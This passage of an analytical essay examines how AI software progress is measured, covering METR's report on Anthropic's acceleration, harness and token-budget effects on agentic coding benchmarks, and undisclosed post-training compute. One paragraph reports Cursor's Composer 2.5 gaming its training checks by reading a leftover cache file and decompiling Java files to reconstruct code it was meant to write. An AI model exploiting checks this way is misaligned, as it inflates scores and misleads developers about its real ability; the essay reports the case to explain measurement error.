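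If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace of capability progress requires fitting two years of effective compute growth into one. For example, if software had been improving threefold a year and training compute had been growing fivefold, effective compute would have been growing 15-fold a year. Doubling the pace would then require annual growth of 15 × 15, or 225-fold. If training compute still grew fivefold, software would have to improve 45-fold.

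A 45-fold yearly gain would be near the top of Ho's range. But if the real speed-up is 1.4, the figure from all developers, the same calculation gives a required software gain of only about 9-fold a year. METR's assessment is therefore good evidence that software progress at Anthropic has sped up, but much weaker evidence about the yearly rate.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but is very uncertain about this share. Other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described early signs that it might soon.

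The 80% figure depends on how we count the compute researchers use for experiments. This compute is separate from the compute used in a final training run, so METR can rule out faster growth in training compute even if experiment compute is part of the explanation. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done would also want to give them more compute to test their ideas.

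Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

where labour includes work by both people and AI. If labour and R&D compute both double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the logarithmic increase. Applied to METR's 80%, this would leave AI's direct contribution at 44% of the acceleration. Tadepalli likewise concludes that the share is below half.

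This correction rests mainly on what Anthropic had a reason to do, but a company with a limited supply of chips might not have been able to expand its experiments so quickly. If AI assistance is the reason the company bought more compute for experiments, we could still count the result as an indirect effect of AI. In that case, 80% is closer to what would disappear without AI assistance, while 44% is closer to what AI would have achieved if the company had not also expanded its experiments.

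Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published report. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence was missing. It also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

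METR received free tokens from Anthropic but no payment. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during or before the work, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's contribution. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question because, according to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which outside analysts have been trying to infer from release dates, benchmark scores and guesses about compute.

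## How much of a score comes from the harness and the token budget?

An agentic score depends on the harness and the token budget as well as the model, so some of what looks like better training may come from a better harness or a larger budget.

### One cycle of a coding agent

At the start of each cycle, the harness assembles the context, which is everything the model reads before it replies: standing instructions, tool descriptions, the task and the record of earlier steps. The harness then carries out the model's tool call, such as a request to open a file, and adds the result to the record.

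Harness designers handle each part differently. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of 13 open harnesses and found seven strategies for shortening a long record. The number of tools the model could call ranged from zero to 37.

Some of these choices affect scores a good deal. Yang and colleagues varied parts of SWE-agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18.0% with the standard design, 15.0% when the agent kept the full record instead of reducing all but the last five results to one line each, and 12.7% when it showed whole files instead of 100 lines at a time. A badly designed tool can be worse than none. With a search tool that showed one match at a time, the model tended to page through every match and resolved 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no search tool.

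Retries matter because some failures have nothing to do with the model's ability. If a reply is malformed, SWE-agent returns an error message and prompts the model again. Without the retry, a formatting error could end the run.

How evaluators grade runs that hit the time limit can matter just as much. In tests by Dan and colleagues, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 runs reached the 50-minute limit. The evaluators graded whatever changes the model had made by then, and 65 of the 78 passed. Counting unfinished runs as failures would have lowered the score from 94.9% to about 85%.

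### What SWE-agent added in 2024

In 2023, Claude 2 scored about 2% on SWE-bench by writing each fix in a single response. GPT-4 Turbo later scored 12.5% using SWE-agent. People sometimes credit SWE-agent with the whole increase, but the model changed too. Yang and colleagues' own SWE-agent results allow a fairer comparison.

| Setup | GPT-4 Turbo, full SWE-bench | Claude 3 Opus, full SWE-bench | GPT-4 Turbo, Lite |
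|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 1.31% | 3.79% | 2.67% |
| Agent with an ordinary command line | – | – | 11.00% |
| SWE-agent | 12.47% | 10.46% | 18.00% |

On Lite, more than half of the improvement came from letting the model act and see the results. SWE-agent's special tools added another seven points and raised the cost per solved task only slightly, from $1.46 to $1.67. A single response cost much less, at $0.13.

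The harness also changed which model came first. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo when each model gave a single response, but lower in SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues had developed with GPT-4 Turbo.

### The same models on two evaluation systems

In January 2026, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To check the effect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems.

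| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Average success rates differed little between Vivaria and Inspect, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. When METR repeated the comparison with three models on its revised tasks, the differences were very small, and o3's time horizon was slightly longer in Inspect.

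Even small differences can change a trend if they mainly affect older models. Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.0 times in Vivaria and 5.5 times in Inspect. An analyst using only those two models would get a doubling time about a tenth shorter from Inspect than from Vivaria.

A follow-up, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), tested whether METR's general-purpose harnesses were limiting models' performance. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's simple loop, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of resampled datasets. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's harness in only 14.5% of resampled datasets, but the difference was not significant.

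Both commercial harnesses are designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user. METR also describes its versions of the two harnesses as unpolished, so the models might have scored somewhat higher with better versions.

### Thirty-five releases of one harness

If harnesses were steadily improving, the same model should score higher in newer releases of a harness. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested this with Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness for its Qwen models. They ran one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, in 35 successive releases, twice on each of the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for 3,500 runs in total.

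The success rate averaged 30.5%, ranged from 23% to 39%, and showed no significant upward trend. One of the earliest releases had the best score. But token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. Longer instructions and tool descriptions explain part of this, and the newer releases also took more steps.

One update shows how a harness change can raise token use unnoticed. Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, released a day apart, developers rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output. The success rate stayed at 26%, but token use rose by 52%. The new code passed all the project's automatic checks, which did not measure token use.

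Much of the 16-point range in success rates could be due to chance. The two runs of a task had different outcomes 12.3% of the time, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release. With that error, we would expect the best and worst of 35 equally good releases to differ by about 10 points.

The study also can't show that harness development has stalled in general, because it covers only one small model and its ten-minute limit per task may have lowered the scores of releases that take more steps.

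### Current models in several harnesses

CAIS ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models on SWE-Bench Pro in OpenAI's Codex and in Terminus-2, a harness that gives a model only a command line. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues published results for three open-weight models in three harnesses on their repaired version of the benchmark. Kimi K3, the strongest of the three, was close to the best proprietary models. The table shows the lowest and highest score for five of these models.

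| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% (Terminus-2) | 54.7% (Codex) | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% (Terminus-2) | 50.7% (Codex) | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% (Terminus-2) | 52.1% (Codex) | 14.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 96.0% (Pi) | 97.7% (OpenCode) | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 84.1% (Pi) | 91.6% (OpenCode) | 7.5 points |

In both sets of results, the harness mattered more for the weaker models. But Kimi K3's scores are so close to 100% that they couldn't differ much between harnesses. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 45 with two of the harnesses and 41 with the third.

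Other benchmarks show larger effects. Gorinova and colleagues point to gaps of 20 points or more between harnesses running Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The results come from a public leaderboard, so differences in settings and effort may account for part of the gap. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between model rankings from different harnesses ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. This suggests that a ranking from a single harness can be quite reliable on one benchmark and nearly useless on another.

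Harnesses can differ more in token use than in score. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a roughly fortyfold gap between the harnesses Goose and OpenCode, although success rates differed by at most eight points.

I doubt that the fortyfold figure is right. For one of the models, it implies that Goose used only about 750 tokens per step, which seems too low for a harness that sends the model instructions and earlier results each time. Goose may have counted only part of its token use. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible contributor.

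### What a larger token budget buys

Because the model rereads the record of the run at every step, the total number of tokens it reads grows faster than the number of steps. If a run starts with 10,000 tokens of context and each step adds 2,000, the model reads about 3 million tokens over 50 steps and about 11 million, nearly four times as many, over 100.

Scores rise with token use only up to a point. *BeyondSWE* (2026) finds that coding performance rises at first as token use grows, then flattens or declines. Many of the high-token runs repeated searches or tried repairs that didn't work. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study of eight frontier models on SWE-bench Verified in which accuracy peaked at intermediate token use. Token use varied up to thirtyfold between runs of the same task.

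These plots don't show that a larger budget hurts, because failed runs tend to be long. An agent that solves an easy task stops early, while one that is stuck keeps going. In a 2025 study that the same paper cites, failed attempts used about four times the resources of successful ones.

A better test is to change only the token budget. METR raised the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the model's preliminary time horizon barely changed, so 8 million was already enough for that model on those tasks.

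Agents also use tokens after they have finished the useful work. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified and graded the code after each step. Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average after its own tests first passed. In mini-SWE-agent, these commands made up 42% of the cost of such runs, and in at least 80% of them the model then submitted the code it already had. Stopping a run once the same code had passed twice saved 23% in a later set of runs and lowered the success rate by one percentage point, though the true loss could have been more than two points.

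### Repeated attempts

An agent can also use a larger budget to start again. If it has a chance p of solving a task, and k attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At Qwen Code's average success rate of 30.5%, two attempts would solve 52% of the tasks and five would solve 84%.

The real gain from a second attempt is much smaller. In Ben Sghaier and colleagues' data, the two runs differed on 12.3% of tasks, so the share solved at least once was 30.5 + 12.3 ÷ 2, or about 37%. The second attempt added 6 points instead of 21 because the model mostly solved the same tasks again and failed the same ones.

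Longer series of attempts show the same pattern. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a model needed five attempts per task to solve at least half of 500 tasks and ten to reach 60%. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would have solved at least 75%. Going from 50% to 60% also raised average token use from 8.2 million to 13.6 million per task.

Even these gains depend on recognising the successful attempt. Benchmark evaluators can run the hidden tests on every attempt, but a developer with five different fixes has no hidden tests. If at least one of the five is correct on 60% of tasks, and the developer picks a correct one in two thirds of those cases, the developer ends up with a correct fix on 40% of tasks. A trend line therefore shouldn't mix best-of-several scores with single-attempt scores.

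### Three ways to make results comparable

The simplest approach is to run every model in the same harness. This stops developers from gaining points through better tools, but it hides how well each model works in its developer's own harness. It can also distort the trend between models. CAIS found that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 scored only about 4 points higher. Progress between the two models would therefore look about 21 points larger in Terminus-2 than in Codex.

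Using the best harness for each model gives a better idea of what each one can do. Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points when both run in Terminus-2, but by only 2.0 if GPT-5.4 runs in Codex. But using the best harness hides how much work went into the harness and how much each run cost. It also rewards developers who try many harnesses and report the highest score, part of which will be luck.

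A third approach compares models at the same cost per task. This prevents a developer from buying a higher score with more attempts, but the result depends on the chosen cost. Suppose model A solves 40% of tasks at $1 each and 45% at $10, while model B solves 30% and 60%. A scores higher at $1 and B at $10, but we need both comparisons to see that B gains much more from extra spending. Dollar costs also include the developer's profit margin or subsidy, so they measure computation only roughly.

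Agents given the same time limit can still have very different costs. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) gave nine combinations of model and harness two hours per task, but none used more than 15% of that time on average. DeepSeek was the cheapest of the nine when run in OpenCode, but in Claude Code it used almost five times as many tokens and had the worst score.

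To measure the trend across models, I would use one fixed harness with a token budget large enough that more tokens no longer raise the score, and then check the main results in each developer's own harness. A curve of score against cost would be better still, because readers could compare models at whatever cost matters to them.

### Falling cost at a fixed score

We can also hold the score constant and measure how fast the cost of reaching it falls. Roodman and Bye (2026) did this for Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* and found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. In their main example, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

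The cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition brings the price down.

Their five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so the 13-fold figure may not apply to agentic coding. *The Price of Progress* (2025), whose data include software engineering benchmarks, found a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

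*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that prices adjusted for model quality roughly halved each year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. This is consistent with Roodman and Bye's results, because they track the cheapest way to reach an old score, whereas buyers often switch to a newer model that does more and uses more tokens.

The fall in costs differs from the fall in training compute because it also reflects cheaper hardware, thinner profit margins and small models that learned from larger ones. It also means that a fixed spending limit quickly covers more work. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a $4 limit would pay for work that cost $52 the year before.

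### Do harness gains count as software progress?

A harness is software, and a better one can reduce the training compute needed for a given score, just as a better training method can. Users benefit from either improvement. Excluding harnesses from measures of software progress would also leave out ideas that clearly made agents more capable, such as letting a model run its code and see the result.

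The case against counting harness gains as software progress is that a harness can raise a score just by spending more to run the model. SWE-agent cost about twelve times as much as a single response, and Yang and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how well twelve single responses would have scored for the same money. Harness gains may also be temporary. Codex's advantage over Terminus-2 was much smaller for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5, so a forecast that extrapolated GPT-5's 25-point gain would probably be too high.

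I think harness gains should count as software progress to the extent that they remain at equal running cost. By that standard, the seven points SWE-agent added over an ordinary command line are software progress, since the cost per solved task rose by only 14%. The gain over a single response reflects both better software and higher spending. Analysts should still report harness gains separately from training gains, because a developer can improve a harness in days without training a new model.

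Separating the harness's contribution from the model's requires running both the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses, and even then there may be more than one answer. Suppose the old model scores 20% in the old harness and 30% in the new one, while the new model scores 40% and 60%. The new harness adds 10 points to the old model's score and 20 to the new model's, so it accounts for anywhere from a quarter to a half of the total 40-point gain. The difference between these estimates is likely to grow as developers use reinforcement learning to train models for particular harnesses.

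## Why does post-training make agentic progress harder to measure?

After pre-training, a model can write code, but it hasn't learned to work as an agent, issuing one command at a time and using the output to decide what to do next. Developers teach this in post-training, increasingly through reinforcement learning. Post-training can triple a benchmark score without any new pre-training, and outsiders usually can't tell how much compute it took or how closely the training tasks resembled the benchmark.

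### How reinforcement learning trains a coding agent

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers turned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct into a much better coding agent. They started with 21,336 public tasks in SWE-bench format, taken from about 3,400 Python projects. They kept 7,249 after removing tasks that had unclear descriptions, had tests that gave inconsistent results over 50 runs, or would require an agent to guess a particular name.

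One task in this format comes from DeepChem, a library for machine learning in chemistry. A user had removed a row from a ten-row dataset, but the function that reports the dataset's size still returned ten. The developers fixed the bug with a single line.

Training on such tasks is a loop:

1. The agent attempts each task in a batch ten times, working in a separate copy of the project each time.
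2. A program runs the tests. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its fix passes and 0 if it doesn't, minus a penalty if it took too many steps.
3. The training program compares each attempt with the other nine at the same task. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on the advantage of each attempt:

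advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If three of the ten attempts pass and none incurs a penalty, the average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.5 and each failure about −0.7. If all ten attempts earn the same reward, the program discards them because there is nothing to compare, so the model learns only from tasks it can solve some of the time. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so even a sensible command becomes less likely if the attempt failed.

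Before starting this loop, Golubev and colleagues had the model attempt every task ten times and then trained it to imitate its own 6,548 successful attempts. The table shows the model's single-attempt scores after each stage, on SWE-bench Verified and on two sets of newer tasks not in the training data.

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | May tasks | June tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
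| Imitating its own successes | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, up to 40 steps per attempt | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, up to 80 steps per attempt | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

Some of the early improvement was in formatting. The original model often wrote commands that the harness couldn't read, or several commands at once. Training also made the model more consistent. Its single-attempt score more than tripled, while the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved at least once in ten attempts less than doubled, from 31.0% to 58.4%.

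If two models have the same pre-training compute but score 11.4% and 39.0%, an analyst who records only pre-training compute will attribute the whole difference to software. The mistake is probably small here because Golubev and colleagues used only 128 GPUs, but large developers use far more compute for post-training.

### Compute that developers don't disclose

Reinforcement learning at first added little to training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek disclosed in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its spending on post-training exceeded 10% of the pre-training cost.

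Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, went much further. In March 2026, it released Composer 2, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The rest went into Cursor's own training, which included further pre-training on code as well as reinforcement learning.

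Most developers disclose less. OpenAI said it trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, but The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* notes that the company has published no absolute numbers. We therefore can't use the ratio to calculate how much reasoning compute went into o3.

In the earlier example, the compute needed for a certain score falls from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 4 × 10²⁴ in 18 months, a fivefold reduction, or 2.9-fold per year. If the later model also used an undisclosed 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, its true total is 8 × 10²⁴, and the reduction is only 2.5-fold, or about 1.8-fold per year.

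| Undisclosed training of the later model, relative to the disclosed 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | True total | Saving | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5-fold | 2.9 times |
| 10%, similar to DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.5-fold | 2.7 times |
| 100% | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5-fold | 1.8 times |
| 300%, similar to Composer 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.25-fold | 1.2 times |

The table assumes that the earlier model had almost no post-training. Post-training's share of compute has grown a lot since 2024, so leaving it out makes recent software progress look too fast. The omissions would cancel out if both models had spent the same share of their compute on post-training. The regression approach has the same problem. When uncounted compute grows over time, the regression attributes its effect to time, and therefore to software.

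### Training tasks that resemble the test

Even without contamination, developers can train a model on tasks very similar to a benchmark's. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which every task is to resolve an issue, as in SWE-bench, and the model makes 64 attempts at each. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports a method for building millions of such tasks, each with a script that returns pass or fail. Reinforcement learning on them raised one small Qwen model's score from about 32% to 42% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

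This kind of practice does produce real skill. Golubev and colleagues' model improved by 28 points on Verified and by 21 and 17 points on the two newer sets of tasks, so most of the improvement carried over to bugs it had never seen. The final stage of training added three points on Verified and nothing clear on the newer sets, but those have only about 40 tasks each, so the difference could be chance. All three sets involve repairing Python projects, so they can't show whether the model got better at other kinds of programming.

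Composer 2 shows how much the measured gain depends on the test. The results in the table come from Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), and both models ran in Cursor's harness.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | 25.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% | 14.4 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% | 8.6 points |

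CursorBench consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, and Cursor trained Composer 2 on tasks chosen to reflect common uses of its product. As expected, the model's largest gain was on CursorBench. Cursor argues that its benchmark is also more realistic, because the requests are short and vague and the solutions change a median of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual. Both the similarity to the training tasks and the greater realism could have contributed to the gain, and the scores alone don't show how much each did.

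Part of the gain also comes from the harness. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the harness it uses for testing, while Kimi K2.5 had to use unfamiliar tools. Composer 2 scored less than a point above the 73.0% that Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual in its own setup.

The same thing happened with its successor, Composer 2.5. On a combined coding index, it scored 63 in Cursor's harness, behind Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code (67) and GPT-5.5 in Codex (65). But *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came first when all three models ran in Cursor's harness.

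Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to exploit weak checks. In some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it, using the program's tests as the reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another attempt, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct code it was supposed to write. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring tools. If a developer misses such cases, the model may use similar tricks on a benchmark, and its score will rise faster than its ability to build features.

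Even without tricks, agentic benchmarks favour the skills that reinforcement learning improves most, because both the benchmarks and the training need tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America explains that choosing a research direction is hard to train because success is ill-defined and slow to confirm. The same difficulty keeps it out of most benchmarks. Progress on automatically checked coding tasks is therefore likely to be faster than progress in programming and research as a whole.

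### Learning from a stronger model

Golubev and colleagues' model learned only from its own attempts and improved from 11.4% to 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Six of the nine coding agents in their comparison instead learned from a stronger model, which is a form of distillation. One of these, SWE-agent-LM-32B, improved by a similar amount, from 14.3% to 40.2%. These scores don't show that SWE-agent-LM-32B's result depended on a more capable model that another company had paid to train.

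Suppose the later model in the 18-month example learned from a teacher model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If we add all of the teacher's compute, the total is 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2.7 times what the earlier model needed, and the saving disappears. But counting all of it overstates the later model's compute if the teacher was also used to serve customers and train a dozen other models.

We can leave out the teacher model's compute when estimating how little compute other developers need to catch up, provided the teacher already exists and they can use it. We have to include it when estimating how fast the frontier could advance on a fixed amount of compute, because a teacher that doesn't exist yet would have to be trained first.

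Distillation also takes place within a single company. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, agentic coding and agentic search. It then used these models to produce training data for the final model. A full compute figure would include the training of every specialist, even though DeepSeek released only the final model.

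### Starting scores near zero

To measure what post-training added, we need a score from before it. We often can't get one for a raw pre-trained model because it doesn't reliably follow the harness's instructions. Of the nine agents Golubev and colleagues compare, only SWE-Fixer-72B started from a raw pre-trained model, and it is the only one with no score from before training.

Models that have already learned to follow instructions do get a score, but reported scores for the same model can vary a lot. Four of the nine agents started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and their developers reported that it scored 6.4%, 7.0%, 7.0% and 14.3% before their training. SWE-agent-LM-32B, one of the four, reached 40.2%, so its training multiplied the score by 2.8 from the highest of these baselines or by 6.3 from the lowest.

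A score near zero can also hide improvements in pre-training. Cursor gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards. If all the copies had scored close to zero as agents before reinforcement learning, an analyst would have credited the final differences to post-training, even though every copy had the same post-training.

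Cursor's experiment suggests that a better way to compare an old pre-trained model with a new one is to give both the same post-training. This is expensive, and it would favour whichever model suits the chosen method, but it would avoid comparing two scores of nearly zero.

### One pre-trained model, many scores

The table lists five agents built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which also show how far scores can vary between agents with the same pre-training. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports the last one, and Golubev and colleagues report the others.

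| Agent | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.4% to 14.3% |
| SWE-Gym-32B | 20.6% |
| R2EGym-Agent-32B | 34.4% |
| Skywork-SWE-32B | 38.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2% |
| SWE-Master-32B-RL | 61.4% |

The agents did not all use the same harness, but that is unlikely to explain a 41-point range. If an analyst assigns the same training compute to all five, the rise from 20.6% to 61.4% looks like pure software progress. Much of it probably is, since developers built better training tasks and found better methods. The rest comes from post-training compute and teacher models, but readers can't work out how much from the table.

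Commercial models have the same problem. Cursor released Composer 2.5 two months after Composer 2, starting from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint but using 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The newsletter post *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own training at 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute. If that is right, Composer 2.5 took almost seven times as much compute as its base model, compared with four times for Composer 2. An analyst who assigned Kimi K2.5's compute to all three models would miss this growth.

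A new model may combine last year's pre-training with this month's reinforcement learning, so its release date is a poor guide to when each part was done. A trend line plotted against release dates therefore mixes progress in pre-training with progress in reinforcement learning, which can advance at different rates.

### A cleaner comparison on a static test

A static test like MMLU makes it possible to compare gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about the same training compute. From MMLU scores, Epoch AI estimated a gain of 2 to 5 times a year, which compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold over the five years between the two models.

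The range is wide, but we can calculate it because GPT-3 can answer multiple-choice questions, and enough other models have taken the same test to show how much extra compute raises scores. As an agent on SWE-bench, GPT-3 would almost certainly score zero, because it can read only about 2,000 tokens at once, which is too few for even a short run. We could still say that gpt-oss-20b is better, but we couldn't say how much extra compute would produce the same improvement.

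Post-training also affects scores on static tests. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which they consider its likely successor with reasoning training. On the science test GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across GPQA Diamond and two mathematics tests, the gains of early reasoning models were equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

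Post-training therefore moved static scores by as much as several years of progress at the MMLU rate would have, or at least more than one. The tenfold estimate also has several of the weaknesses of agentic comparisons:

- **Undisclosed compute.** Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors. If o1 actually took twice as much as GPT-4o, its ninefold gain falls to 4.5-fold.
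- **Longer answers.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without. Ho and Berg estimate that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to its gain, which would make each worth roughly a factor of three.
- **Distillation.** DeepSeek-V3 is the base for the reasoning model R1, but it had already learned from an earlier version of R1. The step from V3 to R1 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

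The gain also varied between tests. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including one in which the model guesses where a photograph was taken.

So static and agentic tests differ in degree. Secrecy and distillation affect both, and longer thinking raises static scores much as a larger token budget can raise agentic ones. But static tests still give the older model a usable score, which makes it possible to measure the gain.

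### How large are post-training gains?

The older estimates concern individual techniques. Davidson and colleagues (2023) made rough calculations, before reasoning models, that a single post-training improvement was usually equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much training compute. These estimates are not yearly rates, and we can't simply multiply them because techniques overlap. For example, prompting a model to reason step by step adds little if the model has already learned to do so.

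Anthropic's safety policy puts progress from post-training at a factor of three a year. Anthropic calls this an informal estimate and doesn't explain how it reached it, so it is weak evidence. MIRI found that the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. That figure combines pre-training and post-training, and it measures progress in catching up to existing capabilities, where distillation helps most.

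Khatri and colleagues took a more direct approach. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments to find out how a model's pass rate rises with reinforcement learning compute. An S-shaped curve fitted the results well:

pass rate = R + (A − R) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the method approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

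Suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, M is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model reaches 40% after 5,000 GPU-hours and 47% after 10,000. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours raises the score only from 56.4% to 58.1%. At that stage, a better method or a stronger base model would help much more than extra compute.

In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. Most of their design choices changed how quickly a model approached the ceiling, but some raised the ceiling itself. For instance, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

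Changes to the ceiling don't fit the usual definition of software progress. No amount of reinforcement learning would bring the model to a pass rate of 0.55 with the old precision, but a finite amount is enough with the new one. The compute saving at that pass rate is therefore infinite, while at 0.40 it could be modest. An analyst who chose a threshold just above an old method's ceiling would report an absurdly high rate of progress.

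The experiments also suggest that we can't just add pre-training and reinforcement learning compute together. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a larger model matched and then surpassed a smaller one while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. How much a FLOP of reinforcement learning helps depends on how good the pre-trained model is, so two models with the same total compute can differ a lot in capability.

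Khatri and colleagues worked mainly on mathematics problems, which a model answers in a single response. The curves may differ for agents that take dozens of steps and get a single reward at the end, and no study of comparable scale covers them. The tenfold gain on static tests is probably the best-documented estimate of the gain from a general post-training advance, but nobody has yet shown that it applies to agentic coding or that it recurs every year.

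### Was the recent growth a one-off?

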